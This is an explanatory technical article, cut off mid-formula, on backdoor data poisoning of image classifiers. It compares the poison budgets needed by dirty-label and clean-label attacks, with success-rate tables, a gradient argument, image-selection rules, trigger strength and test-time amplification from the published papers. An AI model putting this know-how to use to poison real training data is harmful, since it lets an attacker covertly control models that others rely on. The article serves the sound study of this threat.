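# How many poisoned examples dirty-label and clean-label backdoor attacks need for the same success rate

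## The two kinds of attack and how their budgets are counted

In a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning, an attacker alters part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Research on these attacks dates from 2017 and mostly concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker wants the model to assign any picture with the trigger to one chosen class, the target class. The attacker's budget is the number of training pictures they must alter to achieve this.

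*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with "bird" as the target class. In the older kind, the dirty-label attack, the attacker pastes a tiny black-and-white pattern into one corner of a picture of something else, such as a truck, and changes the label to "bird". Only the pattern goes with that label, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of a bird. The standard example is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the pattern, and perhaps some other faint alteration, to a real photograph of a bird and leaves the label alone, so someone checking the data sees a bird labelled "bird". Once the model is in use, both attackers add the pattern to a new picture of a truck and hope that the model classifies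 it as "bird".

Researchers define dirty-label and clean-label attacks in slightly different ways. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call an attack clean-label if the legitimate trainer does the labelling. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an early paper on a related attack that aims at a single test image, "a certified authority" likewise labels the attacker's examples. Tsipras and colleagues go by whether the labels look right to a person. The two tests nearly always give the same result, because an honest labeller labels a picture by what it shows.

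An attacker might accept a larger budget to keep the labels correct because false labels are easy to find. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 and ranked all the images by how badly a small, cleanly trained classifier fitted them. The 300 worst-fitted images included about 20 of the mislabelled ones. Correctly labelled poisons can pass that kind of inspection, and an attacker who only supplies images for someone else to label cannot choose the labels.

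### What counts as success

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. In symbols,

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test image, y its true class, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, f the model and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t is there because a triggered bird that the model calls a bird is no achievement. Not everyone writes it in. The formula that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give runs over all test images. That matters most at the bottom of the scale. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, a paper on a clean-label attack of the same name, measured an ASR of 0.44% on a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor at all. A tenth of the test images are birds, and that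 model recognised about 94% of them, so the looser formula would put the same harmless model close to 10%.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. If it drops, the victim may notice. Clean-label attacks put all the poison in one class, so the overall figure can obscure damage to that class. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the target class alone. When three older clean-label attacks poisoned 70% of that class, its accuracy fell from 94% to around 85%, which lowers overall accuracy across ten classes by less than one point.

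Attacks also differ in how many source classes they cover. An all-to-one attack is meant to send triggered images from every other class to the target class. A source-specific attack is meant to do this for only one chosen class (trucks become birds, but triggered ships need not), and its ASR is measured on that class alone. Zeng and colleagues had to put both kinds of ASR in one table because two of the clean-label methods they compared can only carry out source-specific attacks. The number of poisoned examples needed for one kind of attack can't be taken as the number needed for the other.

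The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends strongly on how visible its trigger may be. Many attacks obey a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 allows a faint shift of at most 16 steps, while a pasted black-and-white patch can use the full 255/255. With the same 25 poisoned images, the *NARCISSUS* attack reached an ASR of 97% at 16/255 and about 31% at 2/255.

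The bound often applies only to the training images, on the assumption that people look at test inputs less carefully. Test-time amplification therefore uses a stronger trigger on test inputs than in the training data. Zeng and colleagues triple theirs, from 16/255 to 48/255. Tsipras and colleagues trained models on a faint corner pattern, then tested them with both the faint and full-strength versions. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded essentially 100% of the time. The same poisoned model can thus have two very different success rates, so a budget comparison is unfair if only one attack amplifies its trigger.

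### Three units for one budget

Researchers state budgets in three ways. The poison count, m, is the number of training examples the attacker alters. The global poison rate is m divided by the size of the whole training set, N. The target-class poison rate is m divided by the number of training examples in the target class, N_t. The target-class rate therefore equals the global rate times N / N_t.

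According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, with exactly 5,000 in each class, so the poisoning rate for the target class is ten times the rate for the whole training set. Seventy-five poisoned images are 0.15% of the training set and 1.5% of the target class. The 25 images in the *NARCISSUS* attack are 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class. When all classes are the same size, the multiplier equals the number of classes, so confusing the two rates on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, produces a hundredfold error.

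Poison budgets are easy to misread because some are shares of the target class and others are shares of the whole training set. Tsipras and colleagues give their clean-label budgets as shares of the target class but, as they tell the reader, switch to shares of the whole training set when they rerun the dirty-label attack. The "1.5%" in one plot and the "0.15%" in the other are the same 75 images. Sometimes the reader has to work out the unit. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 test with a "poisoning rate" of 5%, in which the attacker could reach only a fifth of the target class, or 1,000 images. Since 5% of the whole training set would be 2,500 images, the rate has to refer to the class, which makes it 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set.

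The target-class rate is an awkward unit for dirty-label attacks because the poisoned examples come from other classes and can outnumber the target class. For example, a global rate of 10% on CIFAR-100 is 5,000 images, ten times the size of any class.

Guo and colleagues add poisoned images to a clean dataset, so the target-class rate is m / (m + n), where n is the number of clean images in the class. This makes little difference for small budgets. Adding 75 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 gives a rate of 1.48%, compared with 1.5% for altering 75 of the 5,000 in place. The difference is substantial for large budgets. Altering all 5,000 bird images in place gives a rate of 100%, while adding 5,000 poisoned bird images to 5,000 clean ones gives 50%.

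Target-class rates are also hard to compare between classes of different sizes. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, study datasets in which some classes have far more images than others. In a 2026 supplement, they use the label-consistent attack of Tsipras and colleagues to poison half of the target class in an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. The ASR was 86% when the target was one of the large classes, 94% for medium-sized ones and 31% for small ones, where half the class is not many images. The number of poisoned images doesn't fully explain these results, since the ASR was higher for medium classes than for large ones. For comparing two attacks on the same target class of the same dataset, the number of poisoned images is the safest unit.

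### The ceiling on clean-label budgets

A clean-label attacker who alters existing images can use only those already in the target class, so the poison count cannot exceed the size of that class, whereas a dirty-label attacker can use images from all the other classes. The clean-label limit is tighter in some datasets than in others. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks and defences on four datasets, whose sizes are given below. Classes vary in size in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, so its row gives averages.

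| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Images per class | Clean-label ceiling, as a global rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 10% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 43 | about 912 | about 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 0.5% |

For a clean-label attack with a single target class, a global poisoning rate of 5% therefore means poisoning half of that class on CIFAR-10 and is impossible on CIFAR-100.

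The ceiling in the table applies only to attacks with a single target class. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a clean-label test on Tiny ImageNet at a global rate of 10%, twenty times that ceiling. The attacker can steer inputs to any class, so the attack can draw poisoned images from all 200 classes, and 10,000 images spread evenly come to 50 per class.

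Other attackers can poison fewer images. *Wicked Oddities* considers a target-class-only attacker, who supplies the data for one class and sees nothing else. If that attacker supplies a fifth of the CIFAR-10 target class, they can poison at most 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set.

In practice, accuracy can suffer before the whole target class is poisoned. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the model relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was absent. Fainter alterations do less harm. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports poisoning between 1,000 and 4,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, with overall accuracy falling by only about 4% when more than 3,000 were poisoned. On an unbalanced CIFAR-100, Pang and colleagues had to poison 80% of the target class to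 get two classic clean-label attacks to work, which leaves very little room for a larger budget.

### The budget ratio

To compare the two kinds of attack, let m(s) be the smallest poison count that reaches success rate s with everything else fixed: dataset, target class, model, training recipe, trigger and test procedure. The budget ratio is then

R(s) = m_clean(s) / m_dirty(s).

If R(90%) is 10, the clean-label attacker needs ten times as many poisoned images as the dirty-label attacker to reach an ASR of 90%. If it is 1, both need the same number. If the two attacks use different triggers, the ratio also reflects that difference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using correct labels.

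The definition works best if ASR rises with the amount of poison, which is mostly true. Wu and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 at five global poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that, without a defence, ASR rose steadily in most cases. They also note that results can vary widely depending on which images the attacker poisons, so a single run is weak evidence for m(s).

Experiments also test only some of the possible poison counts, so they can only place m(s) within a range. Tsipras and colleagues, for example, used 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 images. Suppose that, at these counts, a dirty-label attack first passes 90% success with 75 images and a clean-label attack with 1,250. The true thresholds lie between 20 and 75 for the dirty-label attack and between 300 and 1,250 for the clean-label attack, so R(90%) could be anything from 4 to about 62. Ratios published without error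 bars have this kind of uncertainty too.

R can also change with s. It would be constant only if the clean-label curve were the dirty-label curve stretched along the budget axis, and there is no reason to expect that. For example, if a dirty-label attack reaches 50% success with 20 images and 90% with 50, and a clean-label attack reaches 50% with 200 images and 90% with 2,000, then R is 10 at 50% success and 40 at 90%.

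At high success rates, R may not be measurable. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes a clean-label attack on a hate-speech classifier whose ASR rose from 0 to only about 60% as the poison rate went from 0.5% to 10%, so m(90%) lies beyond the range tested. On images, the size of the target class limits the lower bound on R that a failed clean-label attack can establish. If a dirty-label attack needs 50 images and a clean-label attack still fails with all 5,000 in a CIFAR-10 class, R is above 100. The same failure on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, shows only that R is above 10.

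Many papers give both attacks the same budget and report the two success rates. This is a fair test of which attack is stronger at that budget, but it doesn't yield R. If the dirty-label attack scores 90% and the clean-label attack 5% with 50 images each, we can conclude only that the clean-label attack needs more than 50 images to reach 90%. It might need 100 or 4,000. With a large enough budget, both attacks score 99% and look equal, even if one reached that rate with 50 images and the other with 1,000.

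The poison rate at which ASR levels off also depends on the dataset. In the same text-classification tests, ASR was close to 100% at a poison rate of 1% or 2% on IMDB film reviews, but it began to level off only beyond 5% on the hate-speech data and on SST-2, another standard text dataset. At the default rate of 2% in those experiments, adding more poison would make almost no difference on IMDB but would raise ASR considerably on the other two datasets.

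## Why a correct label makes the trigger harder to learn

A poisoned photograph of a bird, correctly labelled "bird", contains two kinds of evidence for its label: the bird and the trigger. The model already learns to recognise birds from thousands of clean photographs, so it can get the poisoned one right without using the trigger. In a photograph of a truck labelled "bird", everything except the trigger points to "truck", so the model can fit the label only by relying on the trigger or by memorising the individual picture. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry give this as the reason the plain BadNets pattern had so little effect on correctly labelled images. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* makes the same argument about text, where a tweet with no hate speech already fits the label "no hate speech"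 before the attacker inserts a trigger.

### The pull on the trigger's weight

A very small model makes the argument precise. Suppose there are two classes, the target class and everything else. The model adds up its evidence into a score z, called a logit, which is positive when the evidence favours the target class. It then turns the logit into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Let u be the part of the logit that comes from natural features, and w the weight that the model has learned for the trigger. Then z = u + w when the trigger is present and z = u when it is absent. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is L = −log p for an example labelled as the target class. For a triggered example with that label, the gradient is

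∂L/∂w = −(1 − p).

Each training step therefore raises w in proportion to 1 − p, the probability the model still gives to the other class. An example the model already classifies confidently hardly changes w.

Suppose that natural features give a logit of +4 to a target-class image and −4 to an image from the other class, and that the model has learned nothing about the trigger yet, so w = 0. The correctly labelled poison then has p = 0.982, and its gradient with respect to w has a magnitude of 0.018. The mislabelled poison has p = 0.018 and a gradient magnitude of 0.982, about 55 times as large.

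The ratio of 55 illustrates one moment of training and is not an estimate of the budget ratio. At the start of training, when all the weights are zero, both poisons have a logit of 0 and pull equally hard. The difference appears only as the model learns the natural features, and it can later grow well beyond a factor of 55. For a triggered truck with a natural logit of −4 to be classified as a bird, w has to exceed 4, and the clean-label pull keeps shrinking as w grows. If the natural logits stay fixed, the training time needed to raise w from 0 to 4 is proportional to the integral of 1/(1 − p) over that range. The integral is about 2,930 for the correctly labelled poison and 5 for the mislabelled one, a ratio of nearly 600.

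Real ratios can be far smaller. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports comparable success on one dataset with 37 dirty-label examples and with 121 clean-label examples, about three times as many.

The small model leaves out variation among images within a class. Suppose nine-tenths of the bird photographs have a natural logit of +4 and the rest are ambiguous, with a logit of 0. Each ambiguous photograph pulls on w with a strength of 0.5, and together they supply about three-quarters of the total pull. A clean-label attacker who poisons random birds thus gets most of the effect from the ambiguous tenth.

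In any network trained with cross-entropy, the gradient on the labelled class's score has size 1 − p, just as in this example. In a deep network, though, that gradient reaches the trigger differently, because no single weight belongs to the trigger and the network's features change during training.

### Loss and noise

If the argument is right, a model with a working clean-label backdoor should depend on the trigger to classify the poisoned training images. Turner and colleagues checked this by poisoning 300 CIFAR-10 images of automobiles, which they had first altered slightly to make them harder to classify. Throughout training, they tracked the median loss on these images with and without the trigger.

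With the trigger, the loss on these automobile images was about as low as on clean images and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end of training, so the model never learned to recognise these automobiles by their natural features, although its accuracy on ordinary test images was good. This is good evidence that a model can rely on the trigger when natural features fail, but weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because these images had been made difficult on purpose.

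In another experiment, Turner and colleagues added random Gaussian noise of varying strength to images of dogs before adding the trigger. A little noise usually made the attack more effective, as we'd expect if the model relies more on the trigger when images are harder to classify. A lot of noise made the attack ineffective, even though it made the dogs even harder to recognise.

Their explanation is that a picture with no recognisable content gives the model no evidence against the label. A weak association between the trigger and "dog" is enough to fit it, but fails at test time, when the trigger has to override a clear picture of something else. The two-class model behaves the same way. A blank image has a natural logit of 0, so its pull has fallen to 0.018 by the time w reaches 4. A mislabelled image at −4 still has a pull of 0.5 at that point, which doesn't fall to 0.018 until w reaches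 8. The best poison therefore contains features that point to the wrong class. Turner and colleagues use this to explain why small adversarial changes, which add features of another class, worked better than blending images with a generative model, which tended to blur them.

"Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks" reports that random crops and flips during training raised the success rate if the attacker put the pattern in all four corners so that it stayed visible. The paper conjectures that this augmentation encourages the model to use the trigger by making the whole classification task harder.

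### Changing only which images carry the trigger

These experiments altered the images themselves. A cleaner test of cause and effect changes only which images the attacker poisons. The trigger, labels, poison count and network stay the same, so a higher success rate must come from the choice of images.

*Wicked Oddities* describes such a test on CIFAR-10. The attacker has only target-class images, so it can't train an ordinary classifier to find the difficult ones. Instead, it runs each image through a network that somebody else has trained, which produces a list of numbers describing the image's features. An image's score is its average distance, measured on these features, from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class, so a bird that looks unlike other birds gets a high score. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. The score had a correlation of 0.504 with a standard measure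 of difficulty that requires training on all the classes.

Another method trains a surrogate model to tell the target class from unrelated images, then picks the target-class images with the highest loss. The table gives the ASR on a ResNet-18 victim with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class. It covers three triggers: the BadNets patch; Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image; and SIG, which adds wave-like stripes.

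| How the attacker chose the images | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.81% | 28.94% | 50.28% |
| Distance, network pretrained without labels | 86.24% | 44.64% | 76.35% |
| Distance, network pretrained with labels | 90.01% | 47.68% | 81.65% |
| Surrogate's loss, unrelated images in many classes | 75.57% | 43.40% | 65.11% |
| Surrogate's loss, unrelated images in one class | 82.34% | 42.99% | 72.93% |

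Every selection method beat random choice for every trigger. With 1,000 random images, the three triggers reached success rates of 78.28%, 44.26% and 78.45%, all lower than with 250 images chosen by the network pretrained with labels. Better selection therefore cut the number of poisoned images needed for the same success rate to a quarter or less. On a VGG19 victim, however, the 250 selected images beat 1,000 random ones only for BadNets.

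The gains were also much smaller on traffic signs. With 5% of the target class poisoned in GTSRB, the best selection method raised the BadNets success rate only from 5.72% to 10.37%. This may be because the models classify about 99% of clean signs correctly, so even the most unusual sign in a class may be easy to classify. The pretrained networks were also trained on ordinary photographs, so they may not identify unusual signs well.

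The variety of classes a model confuses an image with matters as well as the image's difficulty. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted how often a model in training "forgot" each image by switching from the right class to a wrong one. When they poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with BadNets, choosing images at random gave an ASR of 37.24%, and choosing the most often forgotten images gave 71.74%. They then favoured images that the model had confused with a variety of classes, and the ASR rose to 82.13%. That makes sense for an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger has to override the features of every other class. Selection also works with better triggers. With a version of this rule, the *NARCISSUS* attack reached an ASR of 96% with two poisoned images.

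### The same rule with false labels

If difficult images were simply better carriers for a trigger, the rule should help dirty-label attackers too. Wu and colleagues tried this by applying the rule to the whole training set and giving the chosen images false labels. The success rate fell:

| Dirty-label attack | Poisoned images | Random | Most often forgotten | Forgotten, with varied confusions |
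|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25 | 69.25% | 7.00% | 27.55% |
| BadNets | 50 | 80.77% | 53.98% | 54.53% |
| Blended | 25 | 73.01% | 64.07% | 62.66% |
| Blended | 50 | 81.76% | 73.29% | 71.33% |

The paper calls the dataset CIFAR-100 in one place and CIFAR-10 in another. The clean accuracy of about 78% matches that of its other CIFAR-100 models, while its CIFAR-10 models score about 94%. The poison counts are the same either way, because the two training sets are the same size.

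The reversal fits the argument because an image's usefulness to the attacker depends on how strongly its natural features contradict its label. The most useful image is the one that looks least like an aeroplane if the attacker uses correctly labelled aeroplanes, but an unmistakable cat if the attacker labels cats "aeroplane". A cat that the model keeps forgetting has weak or mixed features, which contradict the false label less, so the model needs the trigger less to fit that label. In the two-class model, such a cat might have a natural logit of −1 instead of −4. Its initial pull would be 0.73, not much below 0.98, but the pull would fade at a lower value of w.

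Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a cat is a better choice to poison than even the least typical aeroplane, but they leave the cause to future work. Weaker pull alone does not easily explain the size of the BadNets drop. Odd images may also have peculiarities that a network can memorise instead of the trigger, and with only 25 poisoned images, the result could depend heavily on which ones the rule chose. The direction of the effect is more convincing than any single number, because both selection rules lowered the success rate for both triggers at both budgets.

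### Trigger strength, direction and poison share in theory

The two-class model describes how training moves one weight. Statistical theory asks a different question: how well will the finished model do on inputs that it hasn't seen? Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study an attacker who picks each training example with probability ρ, shifts it by a fixed trigger and labels it as the target class, whatever it really is. They assume that the data in each class thin out steadily in every direction from the class average, as in a bell curve, and that the loss function has no sudden jumps. For a long enough trigger, they prove that

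error on triggered inputs ≤ r/ρ + C(h/ρ)^a.

Here r is the model's error on data like its poisoned training set, and h measures how much clean data lies far out in the direction of the trigger. C and a are constants that depend on the loss function.

The bound shows that a stronger trigger helps the attacker, because it moves the poisoned examples further from the clean data and so reduces h. For a trigger of fixed strength and bell-shaped data, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least, because natural features interfere little with the trigger there. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily faint trigger will work. Otherwise, for the attack to keep succeeding as the training set grows, the trigger's squared strength has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples.

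A smaller poison share ρ loosens the bound. In a BadNets test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that the model assigned 41% of triggered inputs to the target class at a poison share of 0.1%, 92% at 1% and 98% at 5%. But their theorems on when an attack succeeds keep ρ fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the training set. Wang and colleagues leave open how small ρ can be and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

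Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reach a different conclusion about strength. They study linear classifiers on two bell-shaped classes, with about as many dimensions as examples, and an attacker who flips the labels of the poisoned examples. They also find that the best direction is the one in which the data vary least, but in their analysis a stronger training trigger helps only up to a point. Under the squared loss, with a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the model's response to the trigger is approximately

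Aα / (B + Dα²),

where α is the strength of the training trigger and A, B and D are positive and don't depend on α. The response peaks at α = √(B/D) and then declines. The peak also comes at a lower strength when the attacker poisons more of the data.

The two results are compatible because the test conditions differ. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing, so strengthening it in training also strengthens it at test time. Flynn and colleagues fix the test trigger and vary only the training trigger. With a loss such as cross-entropy, a very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that their gradient vanishes. This is the same 1 − p factor as in the two-class model, but here the trigger is what makes the example easy. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned.

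### A theorem for correct labels

Both analyses assume that the attacker changes labels. Wang and colleagues say their method extends to clean-label attacks but only sketch how. In their setting, the training data includes triggered examples from every class, so success on triggered test inputs requires only ordinary generalisation. A clean-label attacker puts the trigger only on birds, so the training data contains no triggered trucks. The attacker therefore has to overcome the weak pull and also get the model to apply what it learned from triggered birds to trucks.

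*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* tackles this problem directly. Its main theorem says that a low training loss guarantees a low error on triggered inputs if the trigger meets three conditions:

- On triggered target-class images, a cleanly trained network gives the correct class an average probability of at most ε.
- The attacker's triggers are similar for images of all classes. A number λ measures this and equals 1 if every image gets the same trigger.
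- Poisoning changes the network's target-class output by nearly the same amount for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger, with an average difference of at most τ.

With identical triggers, and leaving out terms that normally shrink as the dataset grows, the bound is

error on triggered inputs ≤ constant × (R/α + ε + τ),

where R is the average training loss and α now stands for the poisoned share of the target class. The condition on ε is close to a formal version of the competing-features argument, since it requires the trigger to stop the natural features from identifying the class. The condition on τ deals with the move from birds to trucks: the trigger has to work in much the same way whatever picture lies beneath it. *Checkerboard* (2026), which uses a fixed pattern, puts the requirement less formally: the trigger must cause a distinctive and consistent shift despite the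 dominant features of the target class.

The paper also tests the conditions on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Adversarial noise, which hides the natural features but varies from image to image, had an ASR of 22%. A "shortcut" pattern, which a simple model can easily detect but which leaves the natural features usable, had an ASR of 30%. A trigger that combined the two reached 93%. Random noise reached 12% at 16/255 and 99% at 32/255, where it both confused a clean model and was easy to detect. These results support using the conditions to design triggers, but they don't test how the error depends on α.

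None of these theories predicts the size of the gap between clean-label and dirty-label attacks. Calculating the ratio of their poison budgets would require the smallest successful poison count for each attack under the same assumptions. Wang et al. and Flynn et al. analyse changed labels, while the clean-label theorem has no dirty-label counterpart. That theorem also gives only an upper bound on error, so it can show that some amount of poison is enough but not that a smaller amount would fail.

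The two upper bounds can't be meaningfully compared either, because their constants are unspecified. They also measure poisoning differently. One contains 1/ρ, where ρ is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and the other contains 1/α, where α is the poisoned share of the target class. For the same number of poisoned CIFAR-10 images, α is ten times ρ, so a naive comparison would make the clean-label attack seem to need fewer poisoned examples. The gradient argument does predict the direction of the gap for a given trigger on typical images, and it suggests that the gap should narrow when the attacker picks unusual images or uses a trigger that hides the natural features.

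## How success grows with budget in the original attack papers

The first backdoor attackers had little reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed that a customer unknowingly pays an attacker to train a network. The attacker can add images to the training set, change the learning rate or even set the network's weights by hand. The customer checks the finished model's accuracy on clean images but never sees the altered training data, so poisoning a large share of it has almost no downside for the attacker.

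In tests on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the corner, and gave the copies false labels. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. With the single pixel as the trigger, the model gave a label other than the attacker's on at most 0.09% of triggered test images. In some runs they had to adjust the step size or batch size before training converged, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

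Gu and colleagues varied the share of triggered images in the training set. A larger share lowered the error on triggered digits and raised it on clean ones. They remark that the attack works even when triggered images make up "only 10%" of the training set, which is at least 6,000 images, since MNIST has 60,000 training digits. This shows that 6,000 are enough but doesn't establish the minimum.

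### From thousands of false labels to a few dozen

The number of poisoned examples becomes important when the attacker doesn't control training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the clean training data and could only add some mislabelled images to the training set. The attacker wanted a face-recognition network to mistake other people for one chosen person.

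Their blended trigger mixes a second picture into the whole photograph:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x,

where x is the photograph, k the trigger picture and α the blend, meaning the trigger's share of the mixture. A low α in training makes the trigger hard to notice, and a higher α at test time makes it more effective, so this is an early case of test-time amplification. The table gives the success rates for a trigger of random coloured noise with a training blend of 0.2.

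| Poisoned images | Test blend 0.1 | Test blend 0.2 | Test blend 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 230 | 5.06% | 74.70% | 99.92% |
| 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

Reaching 90% success takes at most 115 images with the strongest test trigger, between 577 and 1,154 with the middle one, and more than the largest number tested with the weakest. All three columns use the same training data.

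A stronger training trigger didn't always help either. With 1,154 images and a test blend of 0.1, the success rate fell from 44.90% to 14.17% when the training blend rose from 0.1 to 0.2. This looks like the effect Flynn and colleagues later analysed, in which the response to a fixed test trigger peaks and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger.

The counts look odd because Chen and colleagues apparently calculated them as percentages of the images in one training pass. Their dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, but each pass drew 90 images per person, or 115,470 in all. The four budgets are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that number. The smallest, 115 images, is about 0.02% of the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target person a probability above 0.85, so their success rates are lower than the usual definition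 would give.

Chen and colleagues also tried pasted-on glasses, with a faint version in training and a solid one at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the success rate was above 90% for medium-sized purple sunglasses but 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses. They estimate that the reading glasses need about ten times as many poisoned images, and suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pair of glasses they tried passed 90%. All of these attacks use false labels, so the choice of trigger alone can change the number of poisoned images needed tenfold.

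The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the victim's model. Chen and colleagues repeated the blended attack on a network in which every layer but the last had been trained on clean faces and then frozen. With a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, the attack had reached 95.70% success with 230 poisoned images on the network trained from scratch, but it needed 1,154 to reach 92.70% on the partly frozen one. With the random pattern, it reached 99.86% with 11.

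Tsipras and colleagues reported the first CIFAR-10 budget for the BadNets patch. They reran the attack because Gu and colleagues had not closely studied how many images it needs. Using a standard residual network, they found the attack very effective with about 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set. The minimum could be lower, because the next smaller number they tested was 20.

### Altering the picture so that the model needs the trigger

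Tsipras and colleagues reran BadNets to compare it with their own clean-label attack. Since the patch alone does little on correctly labelled images, they first made each image harder to classify, using one of two methods, and then added the patch.

One uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Write G(z) for the picture that the network makes from the code z. The attacker takes an image x₁ from the target class and an image x₂ from another class, and searches for the codes that reproduce them best:

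zᵢ = argmin over z of ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂.

The poisoned image comes from a point between the two codes:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

At τ = 0 this is roughly the original bird, and at τ = 1 it is roughly the other picture, say a frog. Tsipras and colleagues settled on τ = 0.2. (Their printed formula has the two weights the other way round, but their sample pictures and their choice of 0.2 make sense only in this order.)

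The other method uses adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a classifier fail. The attacker takes a classifier with parameters θ, trained separately from the victim's, and looks for the nearby image on which its loss is highest:

x_adv = argmax of L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, ε is the maximum size of the change, and p is the norm used to measure it. Tsipras and colleagues mainly used ε = 300 with p = 2, which measures size as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size spread evenly would shift each value by about 5.4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search can also concentrate the change in a few places, where it is easier to see.

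The researchers set both limits by eye. Larger values of τ and ε made the attack more successful but the labels less believable, and they chose values at which every image they inspected still matched its label. A clean-label attacker can therefore use fewer poisoned images by making each one look less like its class, so a clean-label budget is hard to interpret without the corresponding limit.

Tsipras and colleagues tested each of the ten classes as the target, with 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 poisoned images. With 75 images, adversarial perturbation exceeded 50% success on only half the classes, so results for one target class may not hold for another. The GAN method was generally weaker.

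The attacker in those tests knew the victim's architecture and had access to the same kind of data. Tsipras and colleagues also computed the perturbations on a quite different network, trained on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes but images from another source. That attack was less effective but still clearly better than the patch alone.

These results are for a solid, clearly visible black-and-white patch. To make it fainter, Tsipras and colleagues added a fixed amount to each pixel where the pattern is white and subtracted it where the pattern is black. On the dog class, the fainter patches no longer worked with 75 images but did with 300. With 300 images, success rose as the amount increased from 16 to 64, then hardly changed up to the full 255.

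Standard training with random flips and crops made a patch in one corner almost useless, so the final attack uses a faint form of the four-corner pattern. With adversarial perturbation, a patch strength of 16 and random flips and crops, it works from about 300 poisoned images, which is 6% of the target class or 0.6% of the training set. That figure depends on making the pattern stronger at test time than in training. Other researchers later reran the attack under different constraints and measured much lower success rates.

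### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

A defender who finds even a faint patch in the training images knows the trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) kept the patch out of the training images altogether. Their victim downloads an already trained network and fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on a new task, here by retraining only the last layer. The attacker knows the downloaded network.

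Suppose the attacker wants trucks with a patch to pass for dogs. They take a dog photograph t and a truck photograph s̃ with the patch on it, and look for an image z that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖₂² subject to ‖z − t‖_∞ < ε,

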